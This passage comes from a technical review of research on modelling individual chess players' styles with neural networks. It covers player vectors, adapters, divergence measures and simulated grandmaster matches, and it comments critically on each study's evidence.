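Their own system, Maia4All, adds an earlier stage of training. They chose the 100 players with the most games in each of the eleven bands and called these 1,100 people prototypes. Each prototype's vector began as a copy of the vector for that player's band. They then trained the vectors and the whole network together on the prototypes' blitz games from 2023, with at most about 2,500 games per person. To predict the moves of 1,100 different people, the network had to become more sensitive to the vectors.

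A second network then takes the new player's moves and gives each prototype a probability of having played them. The program averages the vectors of the most probable prototypes, giving more weight to those with higher probabilities, and uses the result as the new player's starting vector. Finally, it freezes the shared network and adjusts that vector's 128 numbers to make the player's recorded moves more probable.

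Tang and colleagues first match a player to a known "prototype" player, because choosing among known players is easier than predicting moves. When the games came from one of the prototypes, the matching network identified the right one 89% of the time from 800 positions.

Maia4All was tested on 110 players who were not prototypes, ten from each rating band. It learned from each player's first games of 2023 and predicted the player's moves in their last 2,048 positions of that year. Splitting the games by date makes the test more realistic than splitting them at random. As usual, the test left out the first ten plies of each game and moves made in time trouble.

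| Method | 20 games | 50 games | 200 games | 500 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia-2 with the band's vector | 51.46% | 51.46% | 51.46% | 51.46% |
| Maia-2, vector tuned directly | 51.89% | 51.93% | 51.96% | 51.95% |
| Maia4All, starting from the rating | 52.49% | 52.79% | 52.98% | 53.08% |
| Maia4All, starting from prototypes | 53.22% | 53.34% | 53.48% | 53.65% |

With 20 games from a player, the full method gains about 1.8 points over Maia-2. With 500 games, the gain rises to only about 2.2 points. The personal networks of 2022 gained 4 to 5 points, but those players had at least 20,000 games each.

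Freezing the shared network helps when there is little data. With 20 games, also training its weights lowered accuracy from 53.22% to 52.97%. With 500 games, training them raised accuracy from 53.65% to 53.95%, but each player then needs a separate copy of the network.

The test players had evidently played a great deal, since Tang and colleagues also tested the same method with 2,500 games per player. The 20-game condition left out most of their games. A beginner who has played only 20 games may be changing too fast for those games to predict the next 20.

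### Starting from a rating or from similar players

In the table, starting from prototypes with 20 games (53.22%) is better than starting from the rating with 500 games (53.08%). Tang and colleagues conclude that a rating captures only one part of how someone plays, and that similar players provide a better first guess.

They also compared the two starting vectors before any tuning. The prototype start scored 51.67% with 20 games and the rating start 50.08%.

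The second figure is suspiciously low, because the original Maia-2 scores 51.46% with the same vector. The first stage of training changed the network, and apparently nobody updated the band vectors to fit it. If so, the rating start was at a disadvantage for reasons unrelated to playing style. A fairer test would start from the average of the 100 prototype vectors in the player's own band, which would fit the new network and still contain little information about the player beyond their strength. Tang and colleagues don't report this test, so it is uncertain how much of the advantage comes from finding similar players.

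Strength does matter in the choice of prototypes. Accuracy fell when they all came from a single rating range, whether low, middle or high.

### Mixing shared adapters

In Maia-2, the player's vector is an input to the network. *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale* (Omi, Caccia and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the vector to change the network's weights.

They did this with adapters, which are small corrections to a frozen layer. A layer normally multiplies its input *x* by a table of weights *W*. With an adapter, the output becomes

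(*W* + *AB*ᵀ)*x*

where *A* and *B* are narrow tables, here with 16 columns each. If *W* had 256 rows and 256 columns, it would hold 65,536 numbers and the adapter only 8,192.

A separate adapter for every player would still be expensive, and similar players couldn't learn from each other's games. Omi and colleagues gave each of 24 layers a stock of 32 adapters that all players share. A player's own correction is a mixture of them:

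*A*(player) = Σᵢ αᵢ*A*ᵢ  and  *B*(player) = Σᵢ αᵢ*B*ᵢ

The weights αᵢ are positive and add up to 1. One player might use 70% of the third adapter and 30% of the tenth, and another with similar habits would use nearly the same mixture. In practice the network divides every adapter into eight parts and mixes each part separately, so it takes 8 × 32 = 256 numbers to describe a player, which Omi and colleagues call a style vector.

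They first trained a base network on 244 million blitz games by 47,864 Lichess players. They then froze it and trained the adapters and the style vectors together. Average accuracy rose from 54.4% to 59.0%, and ranged from 45% to 69% for single players. This took 12 to 13 seconds of computing per player, compared with about 20 minutes for a separate network. Accuracy stayed within one point of the separate networks. The 47,864 vectors together contain about 12 million numbers, fewer than the base network's 15.7 million.

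The gain of 4.6 points isn't directly comparable with Maia4All's 1.8. The base network's input includes the board but not the player's rating, so the style vector has to supply the player's strength as well as everything else. Information about the players' approximate strength added about one point in the comparisons of the original Maias. The adapters also add five million parameters, which may slightly improve the predictions for every player.

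To add a new player, the program freezes the adapters too and learns only the player's vector of 256 numbers, using 100 games in the main tests. It can also identify an unknown player by fitting a vector to that player's games and finding the nearest stored one. It picked the right player from 47,864 candidates 94.4% of the time. In a harder test, with adapters trained on only 400 people, it identified 87.6% of 10,000 new players.

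These tests used whole games, and Omi and colleagues don't report results with the openings removed. They identified 99.8% of the 400 players from the earlier studies, but a baseline that uses only a player's first five moves had already identified 99.0% of them.

### What happens when vectors are combined

Omi and colleagues tested whether a vector describes a player or just the games it was fitted to. They split each of 50 players' games into 50 separate sets and fitted a vector to each set. Vectors from the same player were far more alike than vectors from different players.

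They then pooled two players' games without labels and fitted a single vector to the mixture. It came out close to the average of the two players' own vectors. In one example, they used Stockfish's hand-written measures, such as danger to the king, to compare the moves of two players with those of a player made by averaging their vectors. The averaged player fell between the two originals.

Vectors can also be mixed in unequal proportions. With *w* for a weaker player's vector and *s* for a stronger player's, the researchers formed

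(1 − λ)*w* + λ*s*

and raised λ from 0 to 1. They did this for 100 pairs and had each mixture play 1,000 games against the stronger player. The mixture's win rate rose roughly in a straight line until it won about half the games. (At λ = 1 the two sides are identical, so an even result is guaranteed there.) Strength therefore changes gradually between two vectors, which would let a developer create opponents at any level in between. It doesn't show that a halfway mixture makes the mistakes of a real player of that strength.

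The last experiment tried to change one habit at a time. Omi and colleagues picked the players whose moves scored unusually high on some measure, such as use of the bishop pair (having both bishops when the opponent doesn't). They calculated

Δ = average vector of those players − average vector of all players

and added Δ to the vectors of 2,000 random players. The chosen measure went up, with modest effects on the others.

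This shows that one can steer the vectors, but Δ may contain strength as well as style. If good players use their bishops better, the high-scoring group will contain many good players, and adding Δ will make every steered model somewhat stronger. Games between the steered models and the originals would reveal this, but the paper doesn't report any.

### Famous players and a different measure

In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026) applied player vectors to 16 famous players, including Capablanca, Fischer, Kasparov and Tal. Only eight of the 16 won the classical world title, though the paper calls them all world champions. The researchers froze Maia-2 and gave each player a vector that began as a copy of the one for ratings above 2000. They left out the prototype stage, and average accuracy rose from 45.0% to 45.5%, similar to what Tang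 and colleagues found without that stage. Alekhine's model gained 1.4 points, while those of Capablanca, Korchnoi and Larsen became slightly less accurate. *Amadeus* later adapted this method for simulated matches between grandmasters.

Sogliuzzo and colleagues argue that accuracy is the wrong measure of style because it penalises natural variation. If a player castles 60% of the time in some position and pushes a pawn otherwise, even a model with exactly the same habits will often choose a different move from the one played.

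They measure the difference between two distributions instead, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If *P* describes the player's choices, *Q* the model's, and *M* = (*P* + *Q*)/2 is their average, then

JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½*D*(*P* ‖ *M*) + ½*D*(*Q* ‖ *M*)

where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same quantity that keeps a search close to human moves. That divergence becomes infinite if *P* includes a move that *Q* never plays. Comparing each distribution with the average avoids this, because *M* includes every move that either of them plays. With logarithms to base 2, the result lies between 0 (identical) and 1 (nothing in common), and it doesn't matter which distribution comes first.

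Three imaginary models of the same player show how the measures differ:

| Model | Expected share of matching moves | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Always castles | 60% | 0.24 |
| Castles 60%, pushes 40% | 52% | 0 |
| Castles 40%, pushes 60% | 48% | 0.03 |

The perfect imitation has the second-highest accuracy and the lowest divergence. The third model reverses the player's preference, yet its divergence is much lower than that of the model that always castles. So a model can score better on divergence by varying its moves, even when it varies them wrongly.

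Exact positions rarely recur, so Sogliuzzo and colleagues couldn't calculate the divergence position by position. They wrote each move as 2,304 numbers describing the board before and after it, and trained a network to compress these to 128. They then reduced the 128 to two with a standard method for mapping complicated data. They divided the map into a 15-by-15 grid, measured the share of a player's moves that fell in each square, and used the divergence to compare these shares.

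The measure tells the players apart. Two sets of games by the same player differed by at most 0.069, and sets by different players by at least 0.101. Players from the same period tended to differ less from each other, so the measure may partly reflect the opening fashions of an era.

| Moves compared with the player's training games | Average divergence | Move-matching accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The player's own test games | 0.046 | n/a |
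| Maia-2 | 0.159 | 45.0% |
| Maia-2 with player vectors | 0.141 | 45.5% |
| Player vectors and search | 0.101 | 26.3% |

Adding a search of 100 simulations per move brought the models much closer to their players by the new measure, but accuracy fell by 19 points. Sogliuzzo and colleagues suggest that the search finds the kind of move the player makes, even when it misses the exact one. They also acknowledge that the search and the compression may simply smooth the distributions, which would lower the divergence without making the play more faithful.

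Smoothing is a plausible explanation for the lower divergence, because without search the models always played their most probable move, like the model that always castles. The study doesn't test sampling moves from the player-specific policy, which would have been the natural comparison. It also compares each search model only with its own player. If Tal's model were just as close to Karpov's games, the lower divergence would have nothing to do with Tal. Even the lowest average divergence, 0.101, is as large as the smallest difference between any two of the real players.

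The fall in accuracy is also strange, because Jacob and colleagues lost at most about four points in their own tests with the original Maias, even with a setting that let the search depart further from human moves. The cause may be something particular to this search or to how Maia-2 evaluates the positions of famous players.

### Routing between grandmasters

Mixture of Masters, the system of Frisoni and colleagues, instead combines models of several people into one player. The team kept the five strongest of its separately fine-tuned grandmaster models, those of Carlsen, Giri, Nakamura, Nepomniachtchi and So. In most layers of the combined network, a small router gives each of the five a weight based on the current game, and the two with the highest weights process the position. The team averaged the five models' parameters for the parts of the network without a router.

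The combined model scored about 69% against the weakest level of Stockfish, counting a draw as half a win. The best single grandmaster model scored 65.6%, and the model they all started from scored 54.1%. All of these models play weakly, even those named after grandmasters. Each of the ten original models lost roughly 13% to 22% of its games by making an illegal move, so part of the combined model's advantage could come from making fewer illegal moves.

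The team also built versions in which each of the five models learned from a random share of the grandmasters' games. These versions played worse, although they had the same size and training, and their routers spread the weight more evenly. The two chosen models held at least 60% of the weight in 84% of cases when each model had learned from one grandmaster's games, but in under 1% of cases when the games were divided at random.

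So dividing the games by player gives the router differences it can use, though they may not all be differences of style. The five collections range from about 5,000 to 11,000 games and mix online and tournament play in different proportions. Dividing the games randomly would have evened out these differences. The router also chooses separately in each layer, so a single move may combine parts trained on several grandmasters' games, and the result imitates none of them.

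Frisoni and colleagues tested whether the separate grandmaster models play recognisably like their grandmasters. They trained an image network to group real games by player, then applied it to games the models played against Stockfish. The right grandmaster was among the network's five closest candidates 72% of the time, compared with 80% for real games. Guessing would score 50% because there were only ten candidates, so the resemblance is weak.

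### Style or a finer estimate of strength

Chess players have no agreed definition of style. Frisoni and colleagues surveyed 50 tournament players, arbiters and other experts, and 80% agreed that one can recognise professionals by their moves. Asked what makes a player recognisable, 88% chose a preference for attack or defence, 68% how the player handles risk, 60% the choice of openings, and only 28% how the player handles endgames.

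Player vectors certainly contain information about playing strength. When Tang and colleagues mapped the new players' starting vectors, the players lay roughly along a line from weak to strong. That order is partly built in, because the prototypes' vectors began as copies of the vectors for their rating bands.

A finer estimate of strength could explain only a small part of Maia4All's gain in accuracy. In the rough formula for the original Maias, accuracy falls by about 0.08 points times the square of the player's distance from the middle of the model's rating band, measured in bands. A player at the edge of a 100-point band is half a band from the middle, which would lower accuracy by 0.02 points. Underestimating a player's strength by 200 rating points would reduce it by only about 0.3 points. The ratings would have to be wrong by nearly 500 points to account for the full gain of 1.8 points.

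The failed attempt to tune Maia-2 directly gives a second estimate. Maia-2 had learned only what separates one level of strength from another, so a new vector could probably express little besides strength. The gain was 0.4 to 0.5 points and stopped growing almost at once, as expected if 20 games were enough to correct the estimate of strength. The gain also includes any correction for Maia-2 having learned from rapid games while this test used blitz.

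A better estimate of strength should help most above 2000, because Maia-2 gives every player there the same vector. But with 2,500 games per player, the version of Maia4All that starts from the rating gained only 1.1 points above 2000, compared with 2.2 points both below 1600 and between 1600 and 2000. Strong players may also resemble one another more, which would reduce the gain from learning their habits.

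The comparison between grandmaster models comes closest to holding strength constant. On a given grandmaster's games, models fine-tuned to the other nine were on average only 0.3 points more accurate than the model they all started from, so learning from players of similar strength added little. The model fine-tuned to that grandmaster was another 1.7 points more accurate. However, openings account for some of the difference, and these models are complete networks instead of short vectors.

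Differences between players of equal strength aren't necessarily matters of taste. A player's vector can record a weakness in rook endings, which is personal but isn't a style in the usual sense.

Swapping the vectors of two players with the same rating would be an easy and direct test of what they encode. If accuracy hardly changed, the vectors would contain mostly information about playing strength and improvements that help predict anyone's moves. Neither Tang and colleagues nor Omi and colleagues report this test.

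### Rocket League and writers

Omi and colleagues also tried their method on Rocket League, a video game in which cars play football. They trained a network on 2.2 million one-against-one matches to predict, from the positions and speeds of the cars and the ball, which of 1,944 possible combinations of controls a player is using. Learning style vectors for 2,000 players, from 100 matches each, raised accuracy from 53.1% to 56.1%. The program also identified 86.7% of 1,000 players among 2,000 candidates.

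Rocket League has no long memorised openings, so the main objection to identifying chess players from whole games is weaker here. It is harder to rule out that the network recognises players by how good they are. The players differ a good deal in skill, the network isn't given any measure of it, and the researchers didn't repeat the test among players of equal rank.

Writers are a useful contrast to chess players because they have no rating. Tang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on books by 100 authors from Project Gutenberg, a free online library. They gave each author a vector, like the prototypes in chess. They then chose 30 other authors who had little text in the library and whose writing the original model predicted badly. A matching network found the two most similar prototypes for each new author, and the researchers tuned only that author's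 vector on 1,000 to 3,000 tokens, or pieces of words.

With 2,000 tokens, the two-stage method had a perplexity of 16.55, compared with 16.84 for tuning a vector directly in the original model. It did better for 22 of the 30 authors and worse for eight. The improvement is small, and the first stage also trained the model much more on old books, which might help with any author in the library. Training on the same books without author vectors would show how much of the improvement comes from the extra training.

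Some of the matches make sense. For Herbert Strang and Richard Stead, who wrote adventure stories for young readers, the network picked Robert Louis Stevenson and Anthony Hope. For Ray Bradbury it picked Emerson Hough, who wrote westerns, and August Strindberg.

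## Eight modelled grandmasters played against each other

Tests of personal models so far have measured how well they predict one player's choices in positions from real games. A model of Magnus Carlsen could also play a model of Hikaru Nakamura, and their games would forecast how the two men play each other. This works only if modelling each player separately is enough. It might not be, because a grandmaster may prepare a special opening for one rival and be happy with a draw against another.

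Karl Hanna of Queen's University Belfast tested this in *Amadeus*, a preprint from September 2026. He modelled eight elite grandmasters without using any games they had played against each other. He then had the models play each other and compared their games with the real ones.

### What a pairing adds to two ratings

The Elo formula assumes that expected results depend only on the difference in ratings, which rules out cycles in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, looked for such cycles between rating levels in over a billion online games. Cycles were most common at ratings of roughly 1300 to 1700 and became less common at higher ratings. This suggests that results between elite players depend mostly on strength, although the study compared rating levels, not individual players.

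Ratings can also put players in the wrong order when there is no cycle. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) describes a case in which A narrowly beats both B and C, while B beats C by a wide margin. B's fitted rating can then be higher than A's.

Neither pattern requires a player to treat a particular opponent differently. Player A may do well against player B because A's usual openings lead to endings that B usually plays badly. Two separately trained models could reproduce that, but not a choice that A makes only against B, because Hanna's models receive the opponent's rating but not their identity.

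### Keeping the games apart

The eight players are Carlsen, Nakamura, Ian Nepomniachtchi, Wesley So, Fabiano Caruana, Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, Levon Aronian and Alireza Firouzja. Hanna chose them because every pair had met fairly often in tournaments broadcast on Lichess. The 28 pairs had played 1,609 games, between 25 and 131 per pair.

The released Maia-3 may have been trained on games by these players, so Hanna trained a network of the same design from scratch. He trained it first on ordinary Lichess games, excluding any account he could link to the eight, and then on broadcast games between other strong players. He then froze this base model and modelled each grandmaster's habits using that player's games against opponents outside the eight.

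The baseline is the base model with no information about each player except a typical rating, from 2751 for Vachier-Lagrave to 2855 for Carlsen. This model has already learned from elite games, so a personal model can't beat it just by playing like a grandmaster.

### Vector replacement and re-ranking

Hanna's vector replacement method adapts the champion vectors of Sogliuzzo and colleagues. It replaces the rating vector for the player to move with a player vector. Changing a rating only moves the vector along a line from weak to strong, but a player vector can lie off that line. Hanna trained the eight player vectors separately.

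His re-ranking method leaves the rating vector alone and changes the scores of the base model's five most probable moves. A small network describes each of these moves with 32 numbers, and each player also has a vector of 32 numbers. The new score is

new score = base score + σ × √32 × cos(move vector, player's vector)

where σ is a learned number that sets how much the player's preferences count, and cos is the same cosine similarity that the identification network uses. Suppose the base model considers two moves equally likely, the cosines are 0.5 and −0.5, and σ has its starting value of 0.17. The player's model then gives the moves probabilities of 72% and 28%.

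The small network learned from all eight players' games together, so these models aren't entirely separate. The data included no games between any two of the eight, but the network could still learn which features of a move distinguish these players.

Re-ranking uses the same formula as Carlson's *Elo-Disentangled Player-Style Embeddings for Human Chess via a Rating-Conditioned Residual Move Model* (2026). Carlson designed the formula to record a player's style separately from strength, and it seems to do so fairly well. When Carlson tried to predict 2,026 players' ratings from their style vectors, a linear formula explained only 6% of the variation.

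Hanna first tested both methods on about 47,000 positions that he had kept out of training, taken from the grandmasters' games against players outside the group of eight. Under both methods, each grandmaster's own vector predicted his moves better than any of the other seven. The gains over the generic model were tiny, at 0.0068 nats per move for vector replacement and 0.0093 for re-ranking. A move that the generic model gave a 30% probability would typically rise to between 30.2% and 30.3%. The two gains aren't comparable, because re-ranking was scored on only five or six moves per position. Hanna also used these games to decide when to stop training, so the gains may be slightly overstated.

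### The Stockfish adjustment

Sampling alone would make the models too weak to pass for grandmasters, so Hanna adjusted the probabilities whenever they played. Stockfish briefly evaluated the model's five most probable moves, and the program weighted each move by

*p* × *e*^(−2 × loss)

where *p* is the model's probability and the loss is how many pawns worse the move is than the best of the five. It then rescaled the weights to add up to 1. An invented example with three moves shows the effect:

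| Move | Model's probability | Loss in pawns | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best move | 50% | 0 | 72% |
| Slightly worse move | 30% | 0.3 | 24% |
| Mistake | 20% | 1.0 | 4% |

The formula has the same form as the solution for KL-regularised search, with values from Stockfish. It makes the players' strength more realistic, but also pushes all eight towards the moves Stockfish rates highly. Hanna reports that, on other data, the formula reduced the differences between the players but did not remove them.

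The adjustment probably weakens some personal habits more than others. Most respectable openings differ in evaluation by only a few tenths of a pawn, so a preference for one of them largely remains. But the adjustment cuts the weight of a recurring mistake by 86% if the mistake worsens the position by a pawn. If such mistakes help decide who beats whom, the adjusted games will only partly reflect their effect. He didn't repeat the main comparison without the adjustment, so the size of this effect is unknown.

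### Measuring the distance from the real games

For each pair and each method, the program played 10,000 games with two generic models, 10,000 with two personal models and 10,000 with each mixed combination. Each side had White in half of them. Hanna then compared the simulated games with the real ones by total variation distance:

TV(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ |*P*(*x*) − *Q*(*x*)|

Here *P*(*x*) and *Q*(*x*) are the shares of real and simulated games in category *x*. Suppose that in real games A wins 30%, draws 50% and loses 20%, and in simulated games A wins 20%, draws 65% and loses 15%. The differences are 10, 15 and 5 percentage points. Half their sum is 15 points, so the distance is 0.15, and 15 of every 100 simulated games would have to change category to match the real shares. A distance of 0 means identical shares, and 1 means no overlap.

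Hanna measured this distance for results (win, draw or loss) and for opening families, such as the Sicilian Defence. The averages over the 28 pairs were:

| Method and measure | Both generic | Both personal | Pairs that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector replacement, results | 0.164 | 0.150 | 22 |
| Vector replacement, openings | 0.554 | 0.537 | 22 |
| Re-ranking, results | 0.163 | 0.163 | 13 |
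| Re-ranking, openings | 0.555 | 0.437 | 27 |

Vector replacement made the results slightly more realistic and barely changed the openings. Re-ranking greatly improved the openings but did not improve the results.

The design of the methods may explain this. A player vector that replaces a rating vector can easily express strength, which affects results. In a later version of his system, Carlson found that Maia-3's rating input is unreliable above 2600, because all players above that level share one small portion of the training data. Hanna's network was trained further on elite games, but its ratings may still be a rough guide to strength among these eight, and vector replacement could correct them. Re-ranking is less able to do that. Carlson also found that knowing the player improved predictions most in the opening, which fits the pattern for re-ranking.

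The two players' effects on the openings seem to be additive. Using re-ranking for only one side lowered the distance by 0.053 or 0.066, depending on the side, and using it for both lowered it by 0.118, almost exactly the sum.

### Swapping the players' identities

Re-ranking might have improved the openings for a reason unrelated to the individual players, such as making all eight models play more of the openings that are popular among top players. To check this, Hanna reassigned the eight learned identities, for example using Carlsen's model for Caruana and Caruana's for So. He calculated the average distance from the real games for each of the 8! = 40,320 possible assignments.

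| Method and measure | Correct assignment | Average of all assignments | Rank of the correct one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector replacement, results | 0.150 | 0.156 | 143 |
| Vector replacement, openings | 0.537 | 0.546 | 1,789 |
| Re-ranking, results | 0.163 | 0.164 | 8,096 |
| Re-ranking, openings | 0.437 | 0.580 | 1 |

For openings under re-ranking, the correct assignment ranked first of all 40,320, ahead even of those that swap only two players. The average assignment did worse than the generic models (0.580 against 0.555), so a typical wrong identity makes the result worse, which rules out an improvement common to all eight. Hanna planned this test after seeing the main results, but the correct assignment would be very unlikely to rank first by luck.

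The evidence that the models reproduce the players' results is weaker. The correct assignment ranked 143rd under vector replacement, in the top half of one percent, but the differences that produced that rank are small. When Hanna replaced just one player in a pair with another of the eight, the correct pair matched the real results better only 60% of the time.

The identity test shows that the models carry each player's openings over to new opponents, but not that this requires a neural network. A program could count which openings each grandmaster chose against outsiders and combine the two players' counts. Simple records of opening moves identified players very well in earlier studies, so they might also work well here, but the preprint doesn't include such a baseline.

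### How small gains per move change whole games

Gains of less than 0.01 nats per move can change the openings so much because the choice of opening depends on a handful of moves, while the average covers moves from the whole game.

Suppose a player makes 30 moves in a game and only one of them decides the opening family. On that move he picks one option 80% of the time and another 20%, while the generic model gives each 50%. A personal model that learns this habit gains an average of 0.19 nats on that move and nothing on the other 29. This averages to 0.006 nats per move, about what Hanna measured. The distance for openings still falls from 0.30 to zero.

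So the average gain in prediction is a poor guide to how realistic a simulated match will be. Both methods ranked the right player first in all eight cases on the held-out games, but that check did not indicate that one method would improve the results and the other would improve the openings.

### How much of the distance is chance

The average pair had played only 57 real games, or about 29 with each player as White. Results from so few games can differ quite a bit from the players' long-run results. If the true shares of wins, draws and losses were 30%, 45% and 25%, a sample of 29 games would be about 0.10 away from them on average.

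Hanna estimated this effect by treating each set of simulated games as the truth and repeatedly drawing as many games from it as the pair had really played. The distances in these draws are roughly what a perfect model would score. Subtracting them from the measured distances gives a rough idea of the error that remains:

| Method and measure | Chance alone, generic | Chance alone, personal | Remainder, generic | Remainder, personal |
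|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector replacement, results | 0.105 | 0.107 | 0.059 | 0.043 |
| Vector replacement, openings | 0.381 | 0.381 | 0.173 | 0.157 |
| Re-ranking, results | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.058 | 0.058 |
| Re-ranking, openings | 0.381 | 0.319 | 0.174 | 0.118 |

Chance accounts for well over half of every distance. It also accounts for about half of the fall in the openings distance under re-ranking, because the personal models spread their games over fewer openings, and a small sample represents a few common openings better than many rare ones. After subtracting chance, the openings distance still falls by about a third, from 0.174 to 0.118, and the results distance under vector replacement falls by about a quarter. These figures are approximate because total variation distances aren't strictly additive.

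Hanna gives margins of error for single pairs but not for the averages. If personal models made no difference and each pair were an independent coin toss, the chance of 22 or more of the 28 pairs improving would be about 1 in 540. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because each grandmaster appears in seven pairs and one good or bad model affects all seven.

### What the simulated games leave out

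The simulated players never resign or agree to a draw. Leaving out resignations probably has little effect on the results, because a grandmaster who resigns would nearly always have lost. Leaving out agreed draws matters more, because two grandmasters may agree to a draw in a level position after 25 moves, while their models play on and one of them eventually loses. Some pairs of grandmasters also agree to draws more readily than others, and the models can't reproduce that.

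Hanna also tried a hybrid in which vector replacement produces the five moves and re-ranking then adjusts their scores. It kept most of both improvements, with a distance of 0.152 for results and 0.444 for openings. But he designed it after seeing what each method did well and tested it on the same 28 pairs, so it needs testing on new players before anyone can rely on it. The study has one author, and no other group seems to have repeated it.

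The eight players are also an unusual group, because they are all within about 100 rating points of each other and earlier studies found strong players hard to tell apart. Amateurs may differ more in their habits, but few pairs have played each other dozens of times.

Hanna can't tell how much of the remaining distance comes from imperfect models of the individuals and how much from the players adapting to each other. He suggests using better individual models and pairs with more games. If a large distance remained, some of the behaviour would probably be specific to the pair. One could also look for such behaviour without a model, by comparing the openings each grandmaster chose against one rival with those he chose against everyone else of similar strength.
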